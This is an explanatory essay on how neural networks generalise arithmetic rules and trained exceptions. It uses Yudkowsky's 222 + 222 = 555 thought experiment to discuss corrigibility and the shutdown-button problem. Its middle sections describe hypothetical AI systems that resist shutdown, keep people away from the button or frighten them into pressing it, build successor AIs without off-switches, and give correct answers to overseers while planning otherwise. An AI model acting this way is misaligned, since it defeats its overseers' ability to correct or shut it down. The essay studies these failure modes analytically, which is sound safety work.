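# When a rule learned in training fails on new cases: arithmetic exceptions and learned values

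## What a finite set of examples leaves open

Machine learning builds software from examples instead of written instructions. The software is usually a neural network, a long calculation whose adjustable numbers, the weights, determine its output. Training changes the weights a little at a time until the network's answers match the examples. Engineers do not write down the rule the network should follow, but supply cases of it and hope the network will treat new cases the same way. Whether it does is the problem of generalisation. The problem applies both to skills such as arithmetic and to the goals and restraints that developers try to train into AI systems. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, linked the two in 2022 by suggesting that a system trained to say 222 + 222 = 555 would probably lose that exception on unfamiliar problems.

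Suppose an engineer trains a network to add two-digit numbers. The 90 two-digit numbers form 8,100 ordered pairs, and the engineer uses a random half of them for training. The training distribution is the range of inputs the examples come from, together with how often each kind of input appears. Trying the network on the other 4,050 pairs is a held-out test, because the sums are new but come from the same distribution. Trying it on sums of three-digit numbers is an out-of-distribution (OOD) test, because training included nothing of that kind. Inputs of a kind that was very rare in training also count as OOD.

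The usual mathematical guarantees cover only new cases drawn the same way as the held-out test. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) explains that the standard theory of learning assumes that the training examples and the new cases are independent draws from one distribution. Under certain conditions, the theory limits the gap between a network's error rate on its training examples and its probability of error on a fresh draw. But a three-digit sum has probability zero under the two-digit distribution, so a network could get every three-digit sum wrong and still have zero probability of error on a fresh draw.

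### Many rules for the same sums

The philosopher Saul Kripke gave the best-known illustration of the difficulty in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). Imagine someone who has never added a number as large as 57. Asked for 68 + 57, this person says 125. A sceptic objects that the answer should be 5, because in the past the person used "plus" to mean a different operation, "quus":

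x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both below 57

x quus y = 5, otherwise

Every sum the person has ever done agrees with quus. It doesn't help to reply that the person is carrying on with the same rule as before, because the question is which rule that was. Kripke writes, "In the past I gave myself only a finite number of examples" (quoted in Sider, *Kripke on Wittgenstein*).

Kripke looked for the facts that give words their meaning, and he thought that none of the obvious candidates worked. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) lists the ones he rejected, including the speaker's dispositions and the greater simplicity of addition. An engineer has a milder problem. The weights of a trained network fix an output for each input, so one can find out what it does with 68 + 57 by running it. The examples leave open which of the many rules that fit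 them training will produce.

In the two-digit case, each of the 4,050 held-out pairs could have any of the 179 answers from 20 to 198, so 179^4050 rules (a number more than 9,000 digits long) fit all the training sums. Only one of them also gets all the held-out sums right. In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues ran experiments on a smaller problem of this sort, with 128 possible inputs and a yes-or-no answer to each. After training on 64 inputs, 2^64 rules (about 20 billion billion) still fit. A learner that picks among them at random does no better than a coin toss on the other 64 inputs.

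Real networks do better than that, so something besides the examples, which researchers call inductive bias, must affect how they generalize. Gordon and desJardins quote Tom Mitchell's 1980 definition, "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" apart from agreement with the examples. Mingard and colleagues' networks were biased towards simple rules, and the researchers could weaken this bias by starting training from more widely scattered weights. With the weaker bias, the networks still fitted all 64 training inputs but made many more mistakes on the other inputs when the true rule was simple. Both versions did badly when the true rule was very complicated.

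No learning bias suits every problem. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, start from David Wolpert's 1996 theorem that every learner's accuracy on unseen examples, averaged over all possible yes-or-no problems, is 50%. They reply that the problems people care about are far more regular than a random one, and that networks favour regularity too. Even language models with random, untrained weights gave higher probability to number sequences that a short program could generate. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, describes this combination as a flexible model with a soft preference for simpler solutions that fit the data. That preference may suit arithmetic less well. Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, traced much of it to the activation function that each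 unit applies to its input, and trained replacements for that function. The replacements barely helped on image classification, but suitable ones could remove a delay seen on small algorithmic tasks, where networks often memorise the training examples long before they get unseen ones right.

### The price of one exception

A preference for simple rules needs some measure of simplicity. A common one is description length, the number of bits (yes-or-no choices) that it takes to write the rule down. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, use a version in which the learner pays once for the rule and then pays again for whatever the rule leaves unexplained:

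total cost = bits to describe the rule + the sum, over all training examples, of −log2(probability that the rule gives to the example's answer)

An exception lengthens a rule by an amount that can be calculated. On a clock face with 113 positions, numbered 0 to 112, sums wrap round after 112, so 100 + 20 = 7. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 ordered pairs of numbers to add. Picking out one of n equal possibilities takes log2 n bits, so naming one pair takes about 13.6 bits, and naming one of the 112 wrong answers for it takes about 6.8 more. The exception therefore adds roughly 20.4 bits, plus a little to mark it as an exception. Addition with one exception is still a very short rule compared with a plain list of all the answers, which takes 12,769 × log2 113 bits, or about 87,000.

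Writing the exception into the rule takes 20.4 bits, which is worthwhile only if the exception appears often enough. Suppose that a learner keeps to plain addition and gives the exceptional answer a probability of one in a million. Each training example that contains the exception then takes about 19.9 bits to encode. One such example takes slightly fewer bits than the change to the rule, and two take more, so a learner that strictly minimized description length would treat a single odd sum as an error and adopt one that it met twice.

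By the same arithmetic, a broad exception can take fewer bits to describe than a narrow one. "Whenever the first number is 22, answer 55" names one number and one answer, which takes about 13.6 bits, against 20.4 for the single pair. Quus also takes about 13.6 bits, for its threshold and its answer of 5. The training data count against these broad exceptions only if they include ordinary sums that contradict them. Where the data lack such sums, a preference for short descriptions favours the exception that covers too much.

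These figures apply to rules in a written language, not to a network's weights. Sterkenburg and colleagues stress that description length depends on the encoding. In a language with a single symbol for quus and none for plus, quus is the shorter rule. Translating between languages adds at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a translation program, but that number can easily exceed 20. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes how differently a network can represent a rule. A small network that had learned clock addition did it by rotating points on several circles at once, at a different speed on each, and then combining the results. Nothing in that procedure resembles a line of code where a programmer could insert "except for this pair". An exception for a single pair is a spike, which takes waves of every frequency to build, while the rule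 itself needs only a few.

The network may have enough spare weights to memorise the exception instead of building it out of waves. Sterkenburg and colleagues recount a 2017 experiment in which image-recognition networks learned thousands of random labels almost perfectly, so networks rarely lack the capacity to memorise. But the methods engineers use to keep networks simple mostly penalise large weights rather than counting the bits needed to specify them. In *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks*, Abudy, Well and colleagues (2025) point out that a weight of 0.02234 is smaller than 0.1 but takes far more digits to specify, so a network can store information in small weights with little penalty. They took networks that solved simple symbol-matching tasks perfectly and continued to optimise them. Under the usual penalties, the networks moved away from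 the perfect solution. On a bracket-matching task, their test error ended 7.5% to 10.7% above the best possible value, compared with 0.1% when the penalty counted bits.

*The Dynamics of Quasiregular Neural Learning* (Sabatelli, 2026) directly examines how networks learn rules with exceptions. It was modelled on the way children say "went", then "goed", then "went" again. Sabatelli trained small networks on a smooth wave with one stretch, about 15% of the range, raised by 0.8. Early in training, the networks had raised that stretch by about 0.65. This fell to 0.43 while the fit to the rest of the wave kept improving, then recovered towards 0.8. This relapse was much deeper when only 2.5% of the training examples came from the raised stretch, and it almost vanished at 40%. When Sabatelli applied the same exception to other curves, the relapse measured 0.356 on one and 0.005 on another. The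 exception could be described in the same words each time ("in this stretch, add 0.8"), so the length of its description cannot explain the difference.

### Five ways of failing

A rule or an exception that held up in training can go wrong on new cases in at least five ways.

1. The rule stops at the edge of the training range. A network trained on two-digit sums gets 47 + 38 right and answers 147 + 38 with 85.
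2. The exception holds only for the exact trained input. "222 + 222" gets 555, but "222 plus 222" gets 444.
3. The system repeats the exception in words but does not use it in reasoning. It states that 222 + 222 = 555, then works out 222 + 222 + 1 as 445.
4. The exception spreads too far. After training on 222 + 222 = 555, the system answers 333 + 333 with 777.
5. The system has learned a different rule, which agreed with the intended one in training. If no training sum needed a carry, a network can add each column separately. That gives 68 for 23 + 45, which is right, and 62 for 27 + 45.

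A learned exception can be too narrow or too wide for the same reason that small sums fit both plus and quus. The one trained case fits both an exception that applies only when the problem is written in these symbols and one that applies whenever a repeated-digit number is paired with itself. Whoever chose the exception may have intended a definite scope, but the example doesn't show what it is.

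*Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (Barman, Naim and Asher, 2026) provides good measurements of failure at the edge of the training range. The researchers trained language models on addition up to a certain number of digits, then tested them on longer sums. Lucie-7B, trained on numbers of up to 30 digits, got 98.6% of sums right within that range, 13.6% with one or two extra digits, and 2.3% with three or four. A smaller model, Qwen3-0.6B, fell from 76% to zero once the numbers passed its training limit of 20 digits. When it was given markers showing which column each digit belonged to, it got 92% right within the range, 73% with one or two extra digits, and 34% with three or four. The markers contain no instructions for adding or carrying, so they changed the model's inductive bias, and this made a large difference beyond the range of the examples.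 These were small models that had to answer without written working, so their scores don't show how well the best current systems can add.

Barman and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion from Kripke. An OOD test is itself a finite list of cases, so a network that passes it may still have learned a quus with a higher threshold. The same is true of a person who passes an exam, so this argument alone cannot show that networks follow rules less well than people do. Their experiments with a stated rule are more informative. They wrote out a digit-by-digit procedure for addition in the prompt and asked models to show every step. Qwen3-32B got 90 of 100 five-digit sums right, but it carried out the procedure correctly in only 24 of those, so most of its right answers did not come from properly following the rule. With 35-digit numbers it got 39 right. The rule here was in the prompt, though, and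 an exception trained into the weights might behave differently.

The wrong rule that happens to agree in training is the hardest of the five to catch. Marty and colleagues give the example of a classifier that should tell water birds from land birds but uses the background of the photograph instead. Their formula favours the background while examples are few, because it is simple to describe and predicts fairly well. It favours the bird's own features once there are enough examples for their better predictions to outweigh their longer description. With still more data, the learner may switch to complicated cues that are peculiar to the training photographs, and fail again elsewhere. In their experiments with coloured and watermarked digits, networks switched from cue to cue much as the formula predicts. By the same formula, more data of the same kind will not help if the wrong rule already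 fits all of it. If no training sum needs a carry, for example, the column-by-column rule gets every sum right. A million more such sums would not count against it, and it would get full marks on a held-out test drawn from them.

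## The thought experiment of an AI taught that 222 + 222 = 555

The sum comes from Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022), a numbered list of reasons to expect that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities at least as broad as a person's, will kill everyone. In item 24, Yudkowsky considers two plans for avoiding this. One is to build an AI that wants what humanity would want on full reflection, so that nobody ever needs to stop it. He thinks human values are too complicated for anyone to get this right on the first try. The other is to build an AI whose goals may be somewhat wrong but which lets its operators correct it, change it or shut it down. Researchers call this willingness corrigibility, and Yudkowsky uses the sum as part of his argument that it won't last.

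He thinks that corrigibility conflicts with skilled planning. An AI is more likely to achieve almost any goal if it stays switched on, or as he puts it, "you can't bring the coffee if you're dead". An AI that plans well enough to cope with unfamiliar situations will have learned to avoid whatever makes plans fail, and being shut down makes most plans fail. Training it to accept shutdown means training an exception into that general skill.

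Yudkowsky imagines a system that has practised so many sums that it has learned arithmetic in general instead of memorising a list of answers. Its trainers want it to say, "as a special case", that 222 + 222 = 555. He allows that they might manage this within a particular training distribution, but he thinks the exception is "incredibly likely to break" on new problems far outside it. In this analogy, general addition stands for planning skill, 555 for accepting correction, and the new problems for the situations that a much more capable AI would face.

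Yudkowsky limits the claim in two ways that affect what could count as evidence for it. The prediction covers only a system that "successfully generalizes capabilities that far at all". Lucie-7B could not test the prediction because it got almost no sums right a few digits beyond its training range, and when a system fails on ordinary sums, its failure on the exception is not evidence for the prediction. He also excludes training on matters about which the system was "previously neutral". For example, a system that knows arithmetic could learn that a # b means a + 2b, because this contradicts nothing it already knows. Most goals are probably neutral in this sense, because skill at planning is as useful for making titanium cubes as for cleaning rivers. Success in training an AI to write politely is therefore little evidence about whether it would go on accepting shutdown.

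Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make much the same point without arithmetic in the online material for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, parts of which appear in the post *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important* (2025). They argue that an AI will get past a programmer's safeguard using the same thinking that gets it past a technical obstacle. Engineers could try "special carve-outs", in which the AI suspends its problem-solving whenever someone is correcting it, but they expect these to be much more fragile than a single consistent set of dispositions.

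### Three ways to make the sum true

What the exception does to the rest of arithmetic depends on how the trainers go about making 222 + 222 equal 555. If they keep all the usual laws, 223 + 223 has two answers. Adding the columns gives 446, but 223 is also 222 + 1, so

223 + 223 = (222 + 222) + (1 + 1) = 555 + 2 = 557

A reader called Catnee gave this derivation in the comments under *AGI Ruin* and concluded that any number could then equal any other. But 446 = 557 implies only that 0 = 111, which makes two numbers equal if they differ by a multiple of 111. This system is still consistent, and is the clock arithmetic of the previous section with 111 positions instead of 113. Since 222, 444 and 555 are all multiples of 111, they all sit at position 0, so 222 + 222 = 555 is true. All numbers become equal only if division is also allowed, because dividing both sides of 0 = 111 by 111 gives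 0 = 1. Even without division, this arithmetic doesn't work for counting apples, since 111 apples would be the same as none.

Another commenter, DaemonicSigil, pointed out that the trainers could avoid the contradiction by redefining addition with a special case:

x ⊕ y = 555, if x and y are both 222

x ⊕ y = x + y, otherwise

This is a close relative of quus. It makes 223 ⊕ 223 equal to 446 and nothing else, because the step that led to 557 relied on regrouping the numbers, and regrouping is no longer safe:

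(1 ⊕ 221) ⊕ 222 = 222 ⊕ 222 = 555

1 ⊕ (221 ⊕ 222) = 1 ⊕ 443 = 444

The order of a longer sum matters too. A shop till that added items one at a time would get 556 for 222 + 222 + 1, but 445 for 1 + 222 + 222.

The system could also keep the law of grouping and still count apples correctly by swapping two numerals, so that 555 stands for the number everyone else calls 444, and 444 for the number everyone else calls 555. Then 222 + 222 = 555 holds without contradiction, but 443 + 1 = 555 and 555 + 1 = 445 hold too, and infinitely many other sums also look different. The system still handles quantities in the usual way and only writes them differently.

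No version can both respect grouping and leave all but a few sums alone. Suppose that the new addition differed from the old one in only finitely many sums. Pick a number z large enough to stay clear of all of them. Grouping then requires

(222 ⊕ 222) + z = 222 + (222 + z)

and so 222 ⊕ 222 has to be 444 after all. The trainers can have a narrow exception that breaks a law, or a lawful one that spreads without limit.

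DaemonicSigil's main worry was about something else. A system with the special-case version of addition has no reason to use it, since ordinary addition is so much more useful. It could define a second operation that works like ordinary addition, and if the trainers blocked that one, it could use the nearest equivalent they had missed. One detour is to multiply both numbers by 4, add them, and divide by 4 at the end:

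222 × 4 + 222 × 4 = 888 + 888 = 1776, and 1776 ÷ 4 = 444

Multiplying both numbers by 4, adding them, and dividing the result by 4 never triggers the exception, because 222 is not a multiple of 4. Multiplying by 2 is less reliable because it turns 111 + 111 into 222 + 222, so the final answer is 277.5 instead of 222. Multiplying by 3 fails in the same way for 74 + 74, so 4 is the smallest whole-number multiplier that always works. A system that scaled its numbers by 4 for an unrelated reason would also avoid the exception.

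A planning AI could get around corrigibility in the same way. It might leave its own off-switch alone, as it was trained to, but build a second AI without one. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore ask for an AI that would install the same off-switch on any machine it builds.

### What would wear the exception away

In a longer reply in the same thread, a commenter considers what it would take for the exception to survive inside a capable system. The commenter imagines a system designed to trace each surprise back to the mistake behind it and correct that mistake. Sooner or later, the system will put two groups of 222 things together and find 444, so telling it once that the answer is 555 won't be enough. The trainers would have to add something that protects both the belief and itself from correction.

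The exception would conflict with the system's other beliefs even if the system never counted anything. A system that looks for general principles will check whether its beliefs are consistent. If 111 + 111 is 222, and four 111s make 444, then 222 + 222 ought to be 444. The system would be under pressure to change one of its beliefs, and changing the exception would require the fewest other changes.

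The commenter then asks what the trainers wanted. Presumably they did not want a system that stalls whenever it encounters arithmetic. They might instead get one that does correct arithmetic internally and treats their question as a test of memory. It answers 555 when they ask, passes all their checks, and still makes plans in which 222 + 222 is 444. This resembles the swap of names, except that the system uses the odd code only with its operators.

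The analogy to values is weakest on the role of evidence. Counting apples can show that 555 is the wrong answer, but no observation can show that a willingness to be shut down is wrong. The closest counterpart is training that rewards finished tasks, since an AI that has been switched off finishes none. Correction by evidence also requires a system that keeps learning. If the weights stay fixed after training, experience cannot remove the exception from them, although the system could still reason its way past it during a long calculation. The private translation carries over more directly, since an AI could give all the right answers about shutdown in an interview and still treat shutdown as an obstacle when it made plans.

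### Saying 555 and believing it

Handoflixue, another commenter under *AGI Ruin*, asked whether the system should also answer "five hundred and fifty-five" when the sum is in words, and whether it should conclude that Alice and Bob have 555 apples between them if they have 222 each. If the exception covers only the typed symbols, it is a memorised reply. Extending it to apples makes it more like a real belief, and brings it into conflict with more of what the system knows.

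A memorised reply is easy to arrange. As handoflixue noted, a programmer could write a line of ordinary code that returns 555 for the input "222 + 222" and passes everything else to the AI, but "that's just bypassing the AI". The code would work every time on that exact input, but it would not change the AI's answer to 888 + 888.

In Yudkowsky's essay, the trainers want the system to *say* that 222 + 222 = 555, but in the comments he recalled having once asked people why it would be hard to make an AGI that *believed* it. He dropped the exercise because so many of them disliked the framing. A commenter called lc found this hard to believe, arguing that any capable researcher could surely explain that a false belief leads to more false beliefs, so the question must have been subtly ambiguous or sounded like a trick. Someone replied that lc had not got the answer right either. Rob Bensinger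 guessed that people had doubted whether the question had much to do with AI alignment, and that Yudkowsky had wanted something closer to a full account of why alignment is difficult. Lc answered that few people would interpret a one-line question that way.

The complaint about the framing seems fair. Readers will think the task trivial if they picture a memorised reply, and close to impossible if they picture a belief that the system uses in all its reasoning. Most of Yudkowsky's argument also depends on the condition that the exception must hold far outside training, which the question as he recalled it leaves out.

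### Building the false belief in on purpose

Koen Holtman replied in the thread that such an AGI would be easy to make if AGI technology existed, and that he had written a paper on how to build one and how this could help with safety. In his approach, counterfactual planning, engineers use a machine learning system to build a model of the world that deliberately differs from the real one. The agent works out which action would score best in the altered world, then performs that action in the real world. If the stop button makes no difference to the agent in the altered world, the agent has no direct reason to keep people from pressing it.

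This avoids some of the difficulties with 555. The system can keep an accurate model for learning, in which the sum is 444, and a false one for choosing actions. Evidence then corrects the accurate model without changing the false one, so nobody has to protect a belief from the system's own learning. Holtman says that the approach suppresses strong direct incentives but can leave indirect ones that also lead to unsafe behaviour, and he does not offer it as a complete solution.

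In *Shutdown Buttons and Corrigibility* (2025), also part of the online material for their book, Yudkowsky and Soares show how such incentives can arise. They imagine an AI that scores outcomes by one rule, U1, while it works, and by another, U2, once someone presses a button telling it to shut down. While it follows U1, it has a reason to stop people from pressing the button, since a press would lead to outcomes that score badly under U1. An obvious repair is to give it one combined rule from the start:

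V = U1, if nobody ever presses the button

V = U2, if somebody does

The AI now doesn't avoid the switch itself, but it prefers whichever rule is easier to score well on. If it expects 10 points from working and 6 from shutting down, it will keep people away from the button. The engineers can rescale U2 so that shutting down is also worth 10, but if a setback then lowers the expected score from working to 7, the AI does better if it can frighten someone into pressing the button.

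Yudkowsky and Soares say that some cleverer repairs amount to making the AI certain that nobody will ever press the button. Such an AI would see a benefit in arranging to terrify its users into pressing the button after every setback. Because it is certain that they will not press it, it would conclude that the arrangement rules out setbacks. The false belief about the button would produce another about setbacks, much as 555 produced 557. Workshops with several mathematicians, including an International Mathematical Olympiad gold medallist, found no good solution, though Yudkowsky and Soares add that few people have worked on the problem.

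In Holtman's design, engineers write the exception into a structure around the learned parts, whereas Yudkowsky imagines trainers putting it into the same weights that hold the skill. Holtman's engineers still need to find how the system's learned model represents the button, and the button's sensor reads 1 whether a person or a falling rock presses it. When critics raised this about his related work, Holtman recommended testing a system in the conditions where it will operate, making sure it never leaves them, and not building systems that redesign their own reasoning. The exception might well last under those restrictions, but they exclude the unfamiliar problems that Yudkowsky's prediction is about. Holtman's reply is therefore better evidence that the exception is possible than that it would survive a large change of circumstances.

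### Whether planning has laws like addition's

The analogy also assumes that skilled planning has a core as tightly connected as arithmetic. Several readers doubted this in the comments on *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important*. The button puzzle treats an AI as something that maximises a single score. One commenter pointed out that people, animals and language models routinely depart from that pattern, and that fixed rules and situation-specific habits often explain their behaviour better. If capable agents can work like that, accepting shutdown might be another such habit, one that doesn't conflict with any general rule behind their planning.

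A defender of the theory of ideal agents compared it to Newton's account of gravity, which remains useful despite its flaws. The reply was that physicists know where Newton's account fails, but nobody has comparable rules for when to trust the theory of ideal agents. The laws of addition are known, and they completely determine the answer to 222 + 222. The laws of planning, if any are as strict, are still in dispute, and nobody has shown that anything determines an agent's attitude to its off-switch in the same way.

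### Training for a rule that nobody can state

Yudkowsky and Soares return to addition in *Shutdown Buttons and Corrigibility* (2025), where it stands for corrigibility itself, a general rule that engineers would like to train but cannot yet describe. In 2022, addition stood for the skill that the AI already has, and corrigibility was the exception. Someone who knows only a few facts, such as 2 + 7 = 9 and 12 + 4 = 16, will find it harder to work out what training data for general addition should contain, or how to test whether a system is still generalising as intended.

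The two uses fit together. If corrigibility had a simple general form that was compatible with skilled planning, training it would mean teaching a rule, and there would be no exception to protect. Yudkowsky and Soares looked for such a form in their puzzles about buttons, hoping it would at least tell engineers what to aim for. Yudkowsky had used addition for a similar purpose in an earlier parable, *Artificial Addition*, in which researchers who don't understand arithmetic argue about how to build a machine that adds. Some want a machine that learns sums or extracts them from the internet, and others want to copy evolution. One researcher objects that such proposals sound like progress but bring nobody closer to "general addition, as opposed to domain-specific addition".

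Modern machine learning has weakened the parable somewhat. The small network that learned clock addition by rotating points on circles found a general method that no engineer had written down. Its trainers didn't need to know the method, but they did need to know the right answers and which sums to hold back for a test. The 2025 remark is about that second kind of knowledge. Its own examples, 2 + 7 and 12 + 4, don't need a carry, so a test made of similar sums could not expose a network that adds each column separately.

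## A small network that learns two-digit addition and fails at three digits

Training a network on every sum in a range can rule out missing carries. Shintani (2026) trained a very small GPT this way in *Arithmetic OOD Failure Unfolds in Stages in Minimal GPTs*. A GPT, the type of network behind most chatbots, reads a string of characters and predicts the next one. The training set held all 10,000 ordered pairs of numbers from 0 to 99, padded with zeros so that every sum had the same length, as in 49+07=056.

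Column addition has only 200 kinds of step, because each step combines two digits with an incoming carry of 0 or 1 (10 × 10 × 2). Two-digit sums include all of them. The units column covers the 100 steps without an incoming carry, and the tens column covers the 100 with one. A three-digit sum needs another column but no new kind of step, yet the network still failed at three digits. To find out why, Shintani gave it extra training to correct one error at a time and looked at which errors it made next.

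### The same sums with an extra zero

After training, the network got 92.0% of the two-digit sums it had trained on exactly right. Shintani then put one more zero in front of every number, so that 49+07=056, for example, became 049+007=0056. Accuracy fell to 0.08%, although the numbers and the carries were the same.

The network had learned a separate marker for each place in the string, and the extra zeros shifted the other characters to later places. In the training format, the third character is always the plus sign and the answer starts at the seventh. In the longer format, the third character is the last digit of the first number, the answer starts at the ninth, and the last three characters are in places that no training sum had reached.

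Shintani also tried other ways of marking position. One gave the same marker to digits with the same place value, and the network using it got 79.9% of sums right in the trained format and none in the longer one. These were simplified copies of published methods, so the result is only weak evidence against the originals. Training on both layouts raised accuracy on the sums with extra zeros to 44.26% but lowered accuracy in the original format to 58.86%. On genuine three-digit sums with no carry into the hundreds, the network got none of 5,000 right over five runs.

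### A hundreds digit that only marks a carry

Two numbers below 100 add up to at most 198, so the hundreds digit of every training answer is 0 or 1, and it is 1 exactly when the tens column carries. A network can therefore get the hundreds digit right in all 10,000 sums by copying the carry from the tens column. For 241 + 320 = 561, this rule gives a hundreds digit of 0 instead of 5, because the tens column doesn't carry.

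To see whether this was happening, Shintani examined how networks trained on both layouts scored the possible digits just before writing the hundreds digit. The marker digit scored higher than the correct one. More training on familiar sums did not change that, but after the same amount of training on sums that targeted this mistake, the correct digit scored higher. On three-digit sums with no carry into the hundreds, the networks then got the first two digits of the answer right 68.9% of the time, up from 0.02%.

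The networks got the whole answer right only 3.3% of the time, because they usually attached the wrong tens and units to correct upper digits. Shintani then compared four equally large sets of extra examples. On sums with a carry into the hundreds, accuracy was 41.6% with a control set, 41.4% with examples that taught only the upper digits, and 51.2% with examples that taught only the lower digits. It rose to 70.0% with examples that taught the lower digits together with the correct upper ones. The networks mainly lacked a way of matching the lower digits to the upper ones.

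A larger network, with two layers instead of one, produced the same ranking and reached 75.3% with the best set. When it got the upper digits right but the answer wrong, the tens digit was the only mistake in 95% to 97% of cases. That digit tended to be too low when the tens column produced no carry and too high when it did. In a final round of ten runs, examples aimed at this pattern raised accuracy from 66.4% to 82.2% on the hardest test, sums that carry into the thousands. By then the network had received several batches of examples aimed at its three-digit errors, so the 82.2% reflects those examples rather than the original two-digit training, which had carried over to almost nothing outside its own format.

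### What a random test would have shown

An engineer who had only the two-digit sums would probably have set aside a random fifth of them for testing. Shintani tried this test on a simple lookup program, which records the column steps in its training sums and uses them to work out new answers. The program got every held-out sum right, because the other 8,000 sums still contained all 200 steps. A network with both of the faults described above could also get them all right, because the held-out sums have the same layout as the training sums and none of their answers has a hundreds digit above 1.

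The results changed when Shintani chose the held-out sums by their structure. The lookup program got none of them right when certain pairs of units digits were missing from training, or when the held-out sums required a sustained run of carries. In another test, training included some sums in only one order, such as 12 + 34 without 34 + 12. The program got 9.1% of the missing sums right, and all of them once it could swap the two numbers. A low score on a test like this points to a particular gap, which a random test would average out or miss.

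In *Learning to Execute*, Zaremba and Sutskever (2014) trained a network to predict the output of short programs, including additions. They listed several ways it could score well without having learned to add, such as ignoring carries, or memorising all the two-digit sums and building longer answers from them. They couldn't tell how much the network relied on such methods, because their training and test examples came from the same distribution.

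### What the remedies add to the examples

Researchers have since worked a lot on length generalisation, which means performing correctly on inputs longer than those in training. A list of sums and answers doesn't show how to calculate the answers, and most of the remedies supply some of that missing information.

A simple fix is to write the numbers backwards. Carries move from right to left, but a language model writes from left to right. To write the first digit of 4444 + 5555 = 9999, it must already have worked out that no carry is coming, and changing only the last column can create one, as in 4444 + 5556 = 10000. Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025), in *The Lookahead Limitation*, found that language models look only one column ahead. This works unless that column adds up to 9. In 147 + 251 = 398 and 147 + 255 = 402, the hundreds and tens columns are identical, but the units column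 changes the first digit of the answer. A model that writes the units first can compute each carry before it needs it. Ni (2026), in *Numeracy in Large Language Models*, reports that models trained from scratch reach near-perfect accuracy on addition with reversed digits.

Other methods supply the column alignment. Abacus embeddings, for instance, mark each digit with its place in its own number, so the units digits of both numbers carry the same mark wherever they appear in the string. The column markers that helped Barman and colleagues' small model served a similar purpose. *Exact Learning of Arithmetic with Differentiable Agents* (Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion, 2025) reports that such position codes, reversed digits and written working have typically extended arithmetic to two or three times the training length, with high but imperfect accuracy. Ni adds that several of these methods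 must be in place from the start of training, so developers often cannot apply them to a finished model.

Written working supplies only the intermediate results that somebody chose to include. *Algorithmic Scratchpads and Curriculum Staging for Arithmetic Reasoning in Tiny Transformers* (2026) describes a small model that added two numbers almost perfectly but got 0.0% of multi-digit multiplications right. For 983 × 43, it got the single-digit products and their zeros right. Its training examples did not break down the addition of the partial products, so it had to add them all in one step, and it wrote 43,992 instead of 42,269.

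Altabaa, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Transformers via Recursive Latent Space Reasoning*, trained networks on sets of linked calculations with up to 32 values. When the networks wrote out their steps in the ordinary way, accuracy fell quickly on larger problems. To reach 128 values, the researchers had to change both the network and its training. The new network repeated the same layers as many times as the problem required and rounded its internal results to a fixed set of symbols, so that small errors could not build up. During training, they gave it the correct value for every step and trained it to recover from mistakes.

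### Exact addition from 225 examples

Papazov and colleagues went furthest with worked steps. Their network moves around a grid, reading and writing one symbol at a time, and learned from complete records of another program doing sums in this way. It needed only 225 decimal sums, none with more than three digits. These included all 100 pairs of three-digit numbers made of one repeated digit, such as 222 + 222 = 444. The researchers found no errors up to 2,450 digits, where their hardware ran out of memory.

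Papazov and colleagues tested repeated-digit numbers at every length because an earlier design, the Neural GPU, made errors on them. The best versions of the Neural GPU could add random binary numbers 2,000 digits long, yet every trained version failed on some very regular sums with only a few digits. Random tests on long numbers had missed these failures, just as random tests on two-digit numbers miss the carry marker. Papazov and colleagues also note that no general procedure can decide whether two programs of this kind always behave alike, so they too had to rely on tests.

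A network's design can do even more than its training examples to help it handle longer numbers. In *On the Spatiotemporal Dynamics of Generalization in Neural Networks*, Wei (2026) built a network with 99 adjustable numbers that applies one small rule at every position and looks only at neighbouring digits. After training on 16-digit binary sums, it added numbers with a million binary digits without error, including a sum in which one carry had to travel across the whole number. *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) reports a similar result for multiplication, with 321 adjustable numbers and inputs 683 times as long as those in training. These networks cannot learn a special meaning for the hundreds place because they apply the same rule to every place.

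Requiring one rule for all the columns of a decimal sum would also affect exceptions. The simplest way to make 222 + 222 equal 555 would then be to let 2 + 2 make 5 in any column, but that would also make 12 + 12 equal 25. The design that best preserves the general rule would therefore spread this exception to every sum with a 2 above a 2.

Ordinary language models can also implement a general method for addition, even where training on sums does not produce one. Rivadeneira Quintero (2026), in *Don't Train It, Write It*, fine-tuned a small language model on sums of up to 12 digits. It got 91.5% right within that range, 13.0% at 13 to 20 digits, and none at 21 to 30. An AI coding agent then added new weights to the same model, designing a circuit for addition instead of training one. The agent could run the model only on sums of up to 12 digits, but in all ten attempts, across two models,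 the modified model solved all 3,000 test sums of up to 30 digits.

The comparison is a little unfair to training, since better methods for length generalisation exist than the one used here. The circuits can also fail when five to eight columns in a row each add up to 9, though this rarely happens with random numbers. Their addition is nearly perfect across lengths, but they respond to only one wording of the question, so they do not work on a sum in a word problem.

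### Borrowing length from a related task

A network's performance on long sums can also depend on what else it has learned. In *Extrapolation by Association*, Cai, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained networks to add numbers of up to 16 digits, with the digits reversed. Networks trained only on this task failed on longer numbers. They also trained networks on addition together with related tasks that used numbers of up to 32 digits. In one version, the related tasks were adding columns without carrying and marking where the carries fall. These networks could often add numbers close to 32 digits long, although they had never seen an addition that long.

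Addition gained nothing when the second task was to copy the first number, so seeing long inputs was not enough by itself. The effect was also unreliable. Five networks that differed only in their random starting weights gave noticeably different results, and accuracy on the longer sums rose and fell during training. The second task helped most when neither task's maximum length was more than about twice the other's.

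Cai and colleagues found some of the same benefit in a language model that had trained on ordinary text and computer code. They took copies of the model from different points in that training and fine-tuned each on short additions. The longer a copy had trained on text and code, the better it did on long sums after fine-tuning, though before fine-tuning the copies could do almost none of these additions.

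### Addition in large language models

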